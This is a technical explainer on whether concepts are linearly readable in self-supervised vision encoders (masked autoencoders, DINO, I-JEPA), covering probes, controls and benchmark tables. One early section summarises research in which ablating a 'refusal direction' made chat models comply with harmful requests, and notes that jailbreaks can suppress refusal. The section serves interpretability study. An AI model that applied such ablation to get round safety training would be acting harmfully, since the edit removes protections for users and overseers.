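# Linear readability of concepts in self-supervised vision models: masked autoencoders, DINO and JEPA

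## What linear readability means and how these models are trained

Self-supervised vision models are neural networks that learn from images or video without human labels or text. In training, the network receives part of an image, or an altered copy of it, and has to predict something about the original, such as the missing pixels or the vector that a second network computes for them. Engineers then reuse part of the trained network, the encoder, to name objects, estimate depth or plan a robot's movements. The encoder turns an image into a representation (also called a latent or an embedding), which is a vector of numbers computed inside the network.

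Researchers have repeatedly found that a concept such as refusal or harm lies roughly along one direction in the space of a language model's representation vectors. People can then read the concept by measuring how far a vector extends in that direction, and edit it by moving the vector forward or backward along it. Some methods for monitoring and controlling language models depend on this. It is not obvious that a model that has never predicted a word would arrange its representations the same way, because text, unlike pixels, comes already divided into categories that people have named.

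### Refusal, the best-known direction

The experiment that most later work starts from comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took chat models, averaged the internal activations over a set of harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Call the difference *r*, scaled to length one, and call an activation *x*. Two edits are then possible:

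$$x' = x + \alpha r \qquad\text{and}\qquad x' = x - (x\cdot r)\,r$$

The left-hand edit, steering, adds the direction with strength α to test whether the output changes as predicted. The right-hand edit, ablation, removes the part of *x* that lies along *r*. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Ablating it at every layer and word position made them answer harmful requests from a set of 100, nearly all of which they refused without the edit. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

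Later work has complicated this. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found whole cones of directions that can each control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages. The same year, Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get round safety training, can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

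Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative check on the single direction in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They built 11 refusal directions from 11 kinds of prompt, ranging from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 in the model they mapped (parallel vectors score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Yet steering along almost any of them pushed the model to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. In Llama 3 8B, deleting one of the 11 directions turned between 14% and 39% of refusals into compliance, while deleting a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompt turned about 70%. The 2024 claim that one direction is sufficient to cause refusal therefore looks sound for models of this size, but deleting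 one direction often doesn't prevent refusal, so whether it is necessary depends on which kind of refusal one tests.

### Probes

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by subtracting averages. The more common tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced. The experimenter freezes the network, so that its weights no longer train, runs labelled inputs through it, stores the representation *h* of each, and fits a single linear layer from *h* to the label:

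$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here *A* is a matrix with one row per label, *b* is a vector of offsets, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts *A* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*(correct label). With two labels, the formula simplifies to *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and the vector *w* is the direction the probe uses to separate them.

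Suppose a representation has two numbers, and a probe for "dog" has *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −0.5. An image with *h* = (2, 1) scores 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probe gives a probability of 0.82 that it shows a dog. If the image does show a dog, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If it shows a cat, the loss is about 1.70, and training shifts *w* and *b* to lower the score. A concept is linearly readable when a probe of this kind recovers it, including on new inputs.

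Some labels defeat any linear probe. Suppose the label is "yes" exactly when the two coordinates have opposite signs, so that (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are yes while (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are no. No straight line separates the two groups. An MLP probe (a multilayer perceptron, a small network with at least one hidden layer) handles it easily. Its formula is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\, g(W_1 h)\big)$$

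where *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. Two hidden units that compute *g*(*h*₁ − *h*₂) and *g*(*h*₂ − *h*₁) add up to 2 for every "yes" point and 0 for every "no" point.

Vision researchers often use a third kind, the attentive probe. A vision encoder usually produces one vector for each small patch of the image, but a linear probe needs a single vector, so researchers have to average the patch vectors or pick one. An attentive probe learns how to combine them. It scores each patch vector against a learned query, converts the scores into weights, and classifies the weighted sum. Because the weights depend on the image, the computation is not linear in the patch vectors. The probe can find the one patch that holds a small object, which averaging would obscure. A high score from an attentive probe is therefore weaker evidence for a concept direction than an equal score from a linear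 probe.

### Four claims that a probe score might support

A paper that reports a successful probe can make any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the representation contains the information, that the information is linearly decodable, that it lies in one or a few directions, or that the model uses it.

The weakest claim is that a representation contains the information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that if a representation preserves all the information in its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Raw pixels, for example, contain the information that a photograph shows a dog, but a useful representation makes that information easy to extract.

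A vision model can contain much more information about an image than a linear probe can decode. A masked autoencoder learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden image patches. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested a large one on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. A linear probe on the frozen encoder reached 73.5% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 79.1% when they also retrained the MLP half of the encoder's last block, and to 81.0% when they retrained the whole block. Retraining part of the encoder goes a little beyond probing, though He and colleagues describe the half-block version as essentially an MLP head. MoCo v3, a rival method that trains an encoder to tell images apart, scored higher than the masked autoencoder on the linear probe but lower once one or more blocks were retrained. Linear probe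 accuracy therefore doesn't reliably rank vision models by how much they represent.

To claim that a concept is linearly decodable, an experimenter has to rule out that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the concept from the representation. Hewitt and Liang check this by training the same probe on random labels. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising. Selectivity is their term for accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

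| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Random-label accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The MLP probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and could have reached nearly all of its score by memorising. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control task on a model with random weights and found that control accuracy fell substantially. If control accuracy depended only on the probe's ability to memorise, changing the representation should have made no difference. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and how easily inputs can be told apart in the representation, so comparing it across two encoders needs care.

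Random-label controls are harder to build for images, because a photograph seldom occurs twice and there is nothing quite like a vocabulary to attach the labels to. Belinkov's review of probing, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), raises the same difficulty for whole sentences. Researchers can instead build the control from whatever shortcut the probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was a state's position, since some positions had higher success rates than others. One control shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat it, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. For a vision encoder, the shortcut might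 be the background, the camera or the website an image came from.

Untrained networks are another baseline. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from networks with random weights, so only how much better a probe does on the trained network reflects what training added.

More probes have failed on new data than on any other test. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for harmful requests on the model Gemma 3 4B scored 99.6% on data like its training set, but 29.5% and 34.2% on two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests. The probe had evidently learned some feature other than harm. Test sets can hide such failures when word counts alone are enough to separate their classes. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a standard test set for detecting whether a model recognizes that it is being evaluated.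 A classifier that only counted words, without using a language model, separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. The result was the same on the usual test set for refusal.

The claim about directions requires more than a separating line. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) define the linear representation hypothesis precisely in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. A concept has a linear representation if switching it from off to on, with every other concept held fixed, moves the vector along the same direction *u* whatever the values of the other concepts. The length of the step may vary. In the usual example, the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".

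A linear probe can succeed even when a concept doesn't move the vector in the same direction in every context. Suppose that switching the concept on moves the vector from (0, 0) to (2, 0) indoors and from (5, −5) to (5, −3) outdoors. These two steps are perpendicular, but the sum of the coordinates is 0 whenever the concept is off and 2 whenever it is on, so a linear probe is perfect.

A natural control is to find the direction again from different material. Noël did this for evaluation awareness in ten language models, using 36 pairs of wordings around identical task text. Two directions from the same wording and different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Collecting more examples in one wording would have made the direction look very stable without reducing the uncertainty that comes from wording. The equivalent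 for images would be to find the direction separately from photographs, drawings and video frames, and compare the results.

Whether the model uses what a probe reads is a separate question that only intervention can settle. Belinkov reports that when Elazar and colleagues deleted properties that probes had read easily, performance on the model's own task did not always fall much. The usual intervention also has a flaw, which *Refit the Probe* (Yuhang Jiang, 2026) illustrates with two coordinates. In the example, a model stores a yes-or-no fact *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, *y*). The old probe no longer works, but a newly fitted one reads *y* from the second coordinate without loss. The model's performance collapses if the rest of the model read the first copy, and doesn't change if it read the second. Neither outcome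 shows whether the model needs *y*, because the deletion left a copy of *y* in place.

The same thing happened in Jiang's real networks, small models that track brackets or check whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Refitted probes recovered their original accuracy in every case he checked. He therefore deletes a direction, refits the probe, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. He then compares the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same size. On this test, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, against less than 3% for random deletions. The method cannot remove information stored nonlinearly, but it suggests how to interpret the refusal results. Deleting one direction shows that refusals are vulnerable to that deletion, and some refusals survived in Joad and colleagues' experiments, as one would expect if other directions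 carry part of the same information.

### Three ways to learn without words

Most of these image models use the same architecture, the Vision Transformer. It cuts an image into square patches, turns each into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which each patch can use information from all the others. The models differ in their training objectives.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) starts from an image of, for example, 196 patches and hides a random 75% of them. The encoder processes only the 49 that remain. A smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoder's output together with placeholders for the missing patches and fills in their pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden set *M*:

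$$L_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ holds the true pixel values of patch *i* and $\hat{x}_i$ the decoder's guess. After training, engineers discard the decoder and keep the encoder. He and colleagues hide so much because an image repeats itself: with only a few patches missing, a network can extend nearby lines and textures and need never form an idea of the object.

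Pixels are a fixed target. If the encoder gave the same output for every image, the decoder could produce only one average picture, and the error would be large. But when the target is itself the output of a network in training, the network can output the same vector for every image, predict it perfectly, and reach a tiny loss without learning anything. Researchers call this collapse, and every method that predicts representations needs a way to prevent it.

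DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trains a student network to match a teacher network. The two receive different crops and distortions of the same image, and the teacher receives only large crops, so the student must often infer the whole from a fragment. Each network outputs *K* scores, which a softmax converts into probabilities. For the student, with scores $s_k$ and a temperature $\tau_s$,

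$$P_s^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau_s)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_j/\tau_s)}, \qquad L_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_{k} P_t^{(k)}\log P_s^{(k)}$$

and $P_t$ is the teacher's distribution. The *K* outputs work like categories, except that nobody chose or named them. Only the student learns by gradient descent. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's: after each step they become λ times their old value plus (1 − λ) times the student's, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1.

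Collapse here means either that one output dominates for every image or that all *K* outputs become equal. Caron and colleagues prevent each with a separate operation on the teacher. Centring subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, which stops any output from dominating but pushes the outputs towards equality. Sharpening uses a low temperature, which has the opposite effect. Two scores that differ by 0.1 have odds of about 2.7 to 1 at the student's temperature of 0.1, and about 12 to 1 at the teacher's initial 0.04. When either operation was missing, the student and teacher converged to the same constant output. The slowly updated teacher also matters, because when Caron and colleagues replaced it with a plain copy of the student, accuracy on ImageNet was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories.

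JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture, keeps the masking of MAE but moves the prediction into representation space. The image version is I-JEPA, from Assran and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*. A target encoder processes the full image, and the training procedure picks out four blocks of its patch representations, each covering 15 to 20% of the image. A context encoder receives a large region with those blocks cut out. A predictor network takes the context representations plus the location of a missing block and outputs its guess. With $B_i$ for the patches in block *i*, the loss is

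$$L_{\text{JEPA}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j\in B_i}\lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j\rVert^2$$

where $s_j$ is the target encoder's representation of patch *j* and $\hat{s}_j$ the prediction. The hope is that the target encoder drops pixel detail which nobody could predict, such as the exact texture of grass, and keeps what is predictable.

A constant encoder would bring this loss to zero, so I-JEPA relies on an asymmetric training procedure to avoid that collapse. Gradients reach only the context encoder and the predictor, while the target encoder is a moving average of the context encoder, much like DINO's teacher. Assran and colleagues found the moving average essential. The loss also doesn't fix a coordinate system. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Social-JEPA* that if the error is zero, it stays zero when every representation is multiplied by the same invertible matrix and the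 predictor is adjusted to match. A linear probe can absorb that matrix into its weights without losing accuracy, though the angles between concept directions may change.

### What next-token prediction has that these lack

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) *y* after a text *x*. In the notation of Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues it does so with

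$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

where *f*(*x*) is the representation of the text and *g*(*y*) is a learned vector for the token. Divide the probabilities of two tokens, take the logarithm, and the sum cancels:

$$\log\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_2\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\big)$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe. Whenever the model has to predict either "king" or "queen", the final representation must encode the choice along the fixed direction *g*(king) − *g*(queen). Training therefore requires every distinction marked by two tokens to be linearly readable at the last layer. Alain and Bengio had found something similar in image classifiers trained on labels, where linear separability rose steadily with depth. They attributed this to the last layer, which has to be linear.

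None of the three vision objectives directly requires concepts to be linearly readable from the encoder. MAE ends in a linear layer, but that layer outputs pixel values, and by default eight decoder blocks separate it from the encoder. DINO comes closest in form because it has a softmax over *K* outputs, but a three-layer MLP separates that softmax from the features people later probe. JEPA compares vectors with vectors and has no categories. If such an encoder has a direction for "dog" or "harm", that direction arose indirectly from training.

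The form of the loss seems to matter. When Caron and colleagues replaced DINO's cross-entropy with squared error and changed nothing else, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 62.4%. This doesn't show that squared error, or JEPA, is bad for linear readability, because the same comparison includes BYOL, an older method that, like JEPA, combines squared error with a predictor network. Without the extra small crops that help DINO, BYOL reached 71.4% and DINO 72.5%.

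It is also harder to test whether a vision model uses a concept, because its output contains no words. A language model steered towards refusal writes a refusal, which anyone can recognise. Steering a DINO encoder only produces another vector, or a new distribution over *K* unnamed outputs. A JEPA predictor can carry the change forward to other parts of the image, but its output is also a representation, which needs its own probe to interpret. Of the three, only MAE has a decoder that turns an edited representation back into an image. For DINO and JEPA, an experimenter has to attach a component whose behaviour is visible, such as an image generator or a robot planner, and any effect then comes from the encoder and that component together.

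## Masked autoencoders and I-JEPA: predicting pixels against predicting representations

Masked autoencoders and I-JEPA both hide most of an image and train a network to predict what is missing. They differ mainly in that masked autoencoders predict pixels while I-JEPA predicts representations. Comparing them is therefore close to a controlled test of whether predicting representations makes concepts easier to read with a linear probe. In 2023 it seemed to, but later experiments suggest that the answer depends heavily on the training recipe and the concept.

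### How I-JEPA sets up its task

When an image is cut into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, I-JEPA has to predict four blocks of about 29 to 39 patches each. The context is a square covering at least 85% of the image, minus every patch that falls inside one of those blocks. This leaves the context encoder with about a quarter of the patches, roughly as many as MAE's encoder receives, but in connected regions rather than scattered across the image.

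The procedure first runs the whole image through the target encoder, then selects the target vectors for those blocks. Assran and colleagues call this order crucial. By the time the vectors are selected, attention has mixed in information from the rest of the image, so the vector for a patch of brown feathers can reflect that the feathers belong to a bird.

The predictor, a narrower Vision Transformer, runs once per target block. It receives a placeholder for each patch it has to predict. The placeholders share one learned vector and differ only in a code for the patch's position.

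To find out what the predictions contain, Assran and colleagues trained an image generator on the predictor's output and drew several samples from each prediction. The samples all showed features such as the back of a bird or the top of a car in the right pose, but fine detail and background varied between samples, so the predictions had evidently left them out.

### The results from 2023

Assran and colleagues compared the two methods using Base, Large and Huge encoders, which have about 86, 304 and 631 million parameters. For the ImageNet tests, MAE trained for 1,600 epochs (passes through the training images), while I-JEPA trained for 600 at Base and Large and 300 at Huge.

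| Test | Encoder | MAE | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe | Base | 68.0 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet, linear probe | Large | 76.0 | 77.5 |
| ImageNet, linear probe | Huge | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet, 1% of labels | Large | 67.1 | 69.4 |
| ImageNet, 1% of labels | Huge | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (small object photographs) | Huge | 77.3 | 87.5 |
| Places205 (scenes) | Huge | 55.0 | 58.4 |
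| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | Huge | 32.9 | 47.6 |
| Clevr, counting objects | Huge | 90.5 | 86.7 |
| Clevr, distance | Huge | 72.4 | 72.4 |

I-JEPA scored higher than MAE on every classification test, with far less training. The 1% test, which leaves 12 or 13 labelled images per class, is only a loose measure of linear readability, because each method's score comes from either a linear probe or fine-tuning (further training of the whole network on labels), whichever was higher. The other rows all use linear probes. MAE scored higher on counting objects in Clevr, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids, and tied with I-JEPA on distance. DINO did much worse than either on distance, at 53.4%, though it reached 80.1% on ImageNet with a Base encoder that uses smaller patches.

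In the most direct test, Assran and colleagues kept the I-JEPA setup and changed only the target. With a linear probe and 1% of the labels, a Large encoder scored 66.9% when it predicted representations and 40.7% when it predicted pixels, although the pixel version trained for longer. However, the masking scheme was chosen for I-JEPA and may have been a poor one for predicting pixels.

### What a linear probe misses

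Kaiming He and colleagues had already reported that their Large masked autoencoder scored 73.5% with a linear probe and 84.9% after full fine-tuning. Much of the 84.9% could have come from the labels, because fine-tuning changes every weight using over a million labelled images, and the same architecture reached 82.5% when they trained it on the labels from scratch. The 11-point gap therefore doesn't show that the encoder already held the extra information in a nonlinear form.

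Attentive probes avoid this problem because the encoder stays frozen. Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, ran both kinds of probe on a range of encoders. The table gives their results for Large encoders on ImageNet and iNaturalist 2021, a collection of species photographs. CAPI is another method that predicts representations of hidden patches, and DINOv2 is a later DINO model trained on 142 million selected images.

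| Encoder | ImageNet, linear | ImageNet, attentive | iNaturalist, linear | iNaturalist, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 75.5 | 79.5 | 51.8 | 76.3 |
| I-JEPA | 68.4 | 72.3 | 41.1 | 61.3 |
| CAPI | 77.6 | 83.2 | 47.6 | 80.7 |
| DINOv2 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.2 | 87.3 |

The frozen encoders of MAE, I-JEPA and CAPI contain a lot of information about species that a linear probe can't extract. CAPI has the widest gap between the attentive and linear probes, 33 points, so predicting representations doesn't by itself make fine categories linearly readable. DINOv2's gap is only 4 points. Some of each gap probably comes from where the information is located in the image rather than from nonlinear coding, since only the attentive probe can pick out the relevant patches.

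Another part of MAE's gap arises because probing only the final layer underestimates what pixel prediction makes linearly readable. He and colleagues found that replacing the eight-block decoder with a single block cut linear-probe accuracy from 73.5% to 65.5% but barely changed the fine-tuned score. When the decoder is too small to turn representations into pixels, the last encoder layers do part of the reconstruction. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the best general-purpose features of a 32-block masked autoencoder as early as block 20.

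### How the ranking changed

The I-JEPA scores in the table above disagree with the 2023 results. Lowe and colleagues measured 68.4% on ImageNet for a Large I-JEPA encoder, while Assran and colleagues had reported 77.5%. For the Base encoder, they measured 67.0% instead of 72.9%, about the same as MAE at 67.2%. Their MAE scores are within a point of the 2023 ones, so the discrepancy is limited to I-JEPA.

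No I-JEPA weights were public at these sizes, so Lowe and colleagues trained their own from an adapted copy of the original code. Changing only the number of images each processor handled at once changed a small encoder's accuracy by about three points. This happened because the code trims every context to the length of the shortest in the batch, always from the bottom of the image, so the encoder rarely receives the lowest three rows of patches. *PhiJEPA* (Yamada and Tsai, 2026) reports 72.1% for a simplified I-JEPA at Base size. The original 72.9% is therefore credible for a well-tuned run, but I-JEPA's lead over MAE disappeared when another group trained the model, so it is weak evidence about the objective itself.

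Lowe and colleagues also compared targets within a single recipe, which is more informative, and found that representations can be much better or worse targets than pixels, depending on which ones are chosen. They trained small encoders for 300 epochs and changed only what the predictor had to output. Linear-probe accuracy, measured on the average patch vector, was 52.9% for pixels and 60.2% for the last four layers of the target encoder. The best target was four layers spread from the first to the last, which reached 67.8% and which they adopted in their method, Bootleg. The average of the last ten layers gave only 44.1%.

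*Stare at What You See* (2022) reports the same pattern in linear-probe results. SimMIM and MAE, which predict pixels, scored 56.7% and 68.0%, while two masked models whose targets came from CLIP scored 75.4% and 78.9%. CLIP was trained on captioned images, so some of the linear arrangement in those two models may have come from language.

Representation targets are also less stable. When Lowe and colleagues trained beyond 200 epochs with only the final layer as the target, accuracy fell and the representations shrank into fewer and fewer dimensions, while the pixel-trained encoder kept improving.

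### Variance and predictability

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that a reconstruction loss rewards features for explaining pixel variance, and that the features that explain most of it carry little information about what an image shows. Pixel prediction might therefore neglect object classes, since large areas of sky or grass account for many more pixels than the shape of an ear.

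They tested this by filtering images before training. When they kept only the highest-variance directions, which explain 90% of pixel variance in TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a classifier reached 45% accuracy. When they kept only the lowest-variance directions, which explain 20%, it reached 55%. They also found that autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first and the more useful ones much later. This fits He and colleagues' finding that MAE's linear-probe accuracy was still rising at 1,600 epochs, while MoCo v3's had levelled off by 300.

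Applying the argument to masking requires care, as a small example shows. Suppose each view of an image supplies two unrelated numbers. One measures texture, with variance 9 and a correlation of 0.1 between two views of the same image. The other measures object class, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The encoder can pass on only one number.

An ordinary autoencoder must reproduce the view it received. It therefore passes on texture rather than class, because losing the class gives an error of 1 and losing the texture gives an error of 9.

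A masked autoencoder must predict a view it did not receive, and the total variance to predict is 10. For a feature with variance σ² and correlation ρ between views, the best guess about its value in the hidden view is ρ times its value in the visible one, which reduces the error by ρ²σ². Texture has variance 9 and correlation 0.1, so it reduces the error by 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. Class has variance 1 and correlation 0.9, so it reduces the error by 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. With these numbers, masked pixel prediction keeps the class.

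Now suppose the encoder compresses both views and the two codes must match. Each code is scaled to variance 1 so that it cannot collapse to a constant. The expected squared difference between the codes is then 2(1 − ρ), which is 1.8 for texture and 0.2 for class. This objective also keeps the class, but the variances of texture and class no longer affect which one it keeps.

The two predictive objectives give different results when texture is easier to predict. Suppose its correlation is 0.4, as it might be when the hidden patch is right next to a visible one.

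| Objective | What it rewards | Texture, ρ = 0.1 | Texture, ρ = 0.4 | Class, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the same view | σ² | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Predict the other view's pixels | ρ²σ² | 0.09 | 1.44 | 0.81 |
| Match the other view's code | ρ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With the more predictable texture, pixel prediction switches to keeping the texture, while code matching still keeps the class. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) solved the general case for linear encoders. For uncorrelated features, their solutions give the same ranking as the last two rows. I-JEPA has no explicit rule that fixes the variance of its codes, but in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias in deep linear versions of such models. These versions favour features with high regression coefficients. In the example,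 these coefficients are the correlations.

The example also helps explain why the choice of mask matters so much. A large hidden block is far from most visible patches, which weakens the correlation between their textures but hardly affects the object's class. Yamada and Tsai's encoder dropped from 72.1% to 50.2% when they replaced its large target block with the same number of scattered patches. Lowe and colleagues' small encoder fell from 67.8% to 32.3% with MAE's random masks. An ordinary MAE of the same size and training length scored 44.7%, so pixels were the better target under MAE's masks. Lowe and colleagues attribute their encoder's drop to the strong correlation between neighbouring patches' representations, especially in deep layers, which lets the predictor succeed by copying.

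Matching codes rewards any predictable feature, meaningful or not, and copying is one result. A colour cast over the whole photograph has a correlation near 1, so it would be rewarded more than the object class. This is why methods that compare views distort colours heavily.

The encoder in the example outputs one number per patch, but a Large encoder outputs 1,024, so it has room for both texture and class. Variance explains which features training favours, but not why the encoder stores some of what it keeps in a form that linear probes can't read.

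### Where pixels do as well or better

If the variance argument is right, pixel prediction should do well when the important features dominate the image. Balestriero and LeCun found this for pictures without backgrounds, where a reconstruction code with a fifth as many numbers as the image was enough to classify the images well. Backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution each worsened the mismatch between reconstruction and classification. MAE's lead on counting in Clevr is consistent with this, since the scenes contain little except the objects. In Lowe and colleagues' tests of Large encoders, MAE also scored 45.4% on a group of counting and geometry tasks, most of them in synthetic images, compared with 38.0% for I-JEPA and 42.5% for DINOv2.

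Van Assel and colleagues tested the opposite prediction by degrading ImageNet photographs with noise, blur or coarse pixels. From the mildest to the most severe setting, linear-probe accuracy fell by a relative average of 25% for MAE and 10.5% for DINO. Irrelevant variation did hurt the pixel-trained encoder more, but this can't be attributed to the training target alone, because DINO's training already includes distorted images, while MAE's normally uses only crops and flips.

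The most serious counterexample is Pixio, a masked autoencoder that Yang and colleagues trained on 2 billion images from the web. They kept pixels as the target but deepened the decoder and hid squares of 4 by 4 patches instead of single patches. Then they froze the encoder and fitted a linear layer to predict depth in photographs of rooms. The predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 90.8% of pixels with Pixio, compared with 76.3% with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, which had a larger encoder. Depth was therefore more linearly readable from an encoder trained to predict pixels than from the leading alternative. One likely reason is that the layout of a room affects nearly every pixel, so a network can hardly predict the pixels without encoding the layout.

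The Pixio results don't settle the question for object classes. Yang and colleagues mainly evaluated the model on depth estimation, 3D reconstruction, segmentation and robot control, arguing that other kinds of model now handle classification better. On segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, Pixio roughly matched DINOv3.

### Photographs with one object in the middle

Most of the evidence that representation targets help comes from ImageNet, which may exaggerate their benefit. Its photographs usually show one main object near the centre, so two parts of a picture nearly always share a class. That is why class has a high correlation in the worked example. In a street scene, a visible car may be little help in predicting the hidden shopfront beside it, and the correlation could be much lower.

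Yang and colleagues make a related complaint about training data. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images chosen for their similarity to benchmark images, and on some benchmark training sets directly, with images repeated up to 100 times. DINOv2's data also included over a million street-level photographs from one collection, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this is why it does well on driving scenes. The choice of data may contribute as much as the training objective to DINOv2's high linear-probe scores in the second table.

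Tests on other images partly answer the objection. Lowe and colleagues fitted a linear layer to label each region in ADE20K, a collection of cluttered scenes, and measured how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. Large encoders trained only on ImageNet scored 34.7% with Bootleg's representation targets, 28.8% with MAE and 21.8% with I-JEPA. Bootleg's targets kept their advantage over MAE's pixel targets on pictures with many objects, but I-JEPA's did not. Yamada and Tsai ran a harder test on another segmentation set, PASCAL VOC. They hid part of each image and applied a linear probe to the predictor's guesses about the hidden part. The probe recovered the hidden categories with an overlap of 44.3% for their simplified I-JEPA and 49.1% for an improved version, so the predicted vectors carry readable information about objects hidden from the encoder.

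All of these encoders learned from ImageNet's centred objects, even when they were tested on cluttered images. Assran and colleagues also trained I-JEPA on a larger version of ImageNet, which raised its linear-probe score on iNaturalist from 47.6% to 50.5% and slightly lowered it on Places205, but that collection also consists of pictures gathered to illustrate named things. Pixio shows that pixel prediction works on loosely filtered web images. Training I-JEPA on the same 2 billion images, with masks of similar size, would show whether predicting representations requires training images with centred objects.

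## DINOv2: thousands of visual concepts and the shape of its representation space

Of the Large encoders that Lowe and colleagues tested, DINOv2 had the highest linear-probe scores, and its attentive-probe scores were barely higher. If any vision model stores concepts along single directions without learning from text, DINOv2 is a likely candidate.

### Probe results from DINO to DINOv3

*CODI* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists linear-probe scores for several generations of the DINO family. iBOT is a successor to DINO that adds a second task, predicting the teacher's output for hidden patches. The DINOv2 models at these sizes learned by imitating a larger DINOv2. The segmentation column in the table gives overlap scores on ADE20K.

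| Encoder | Training images | ImageNet, linear | ADE20K segmentation, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, Small | ImageNet | 76.0 | 23.1 |
| iBOT, Small | ImageNet | 77.0 | 28.5 |
| DINOv2, Small | 142 million selected | 80.4 | 43.5 |
| DINOv2, Base | 142 million selected | 83.9 | 46.3 |
| DINOv2, Large | 142 million selected | 85.9 | 46.5 |

Segmentation improved far more than classification from DINO to DINOv2, mostly because of the extra images and the larger model to imitate rather than the loss. When Dai and colleagues trained a Small encoder with DINOv2's recipe on ImageNet alone, it scored 29.6% on ADE20K, so those two changes account for about 14 points of the 20-point gain.

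*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026) scaled the method up to about 7 billion parameters and 1.7 billion images. On ImageNet, self-supervised encoders have caught up with those trained on labels or captions, and linear-probe scores have levelled off. A shortened DINOv3 training run scored 87.2% on ImageNet and 87.0% on iNaturalist species. The same run on unselected web images scored 84.8% and 70.1%, respectively. The choice of training images therefore strongly affects whether fine categories are linearly readable.

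*DINOcular* (2026) reports the newest segmentation figures. A linear probe on a Base DINOv3 encoder scored 51.8% on ADE20K and 71.5% on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Siméoni and colleagues report 63.0% on ADE20K, but for a complete segmentation system built on a frozen DINOv3 rather than a linear probe. Scores also depend on image resolution. In *CanViT* (2026), a linear probe on a Small DINOv3 encoder scored only 25.2% on images 128 pixels wide, which the encoder divides into 64 patches.

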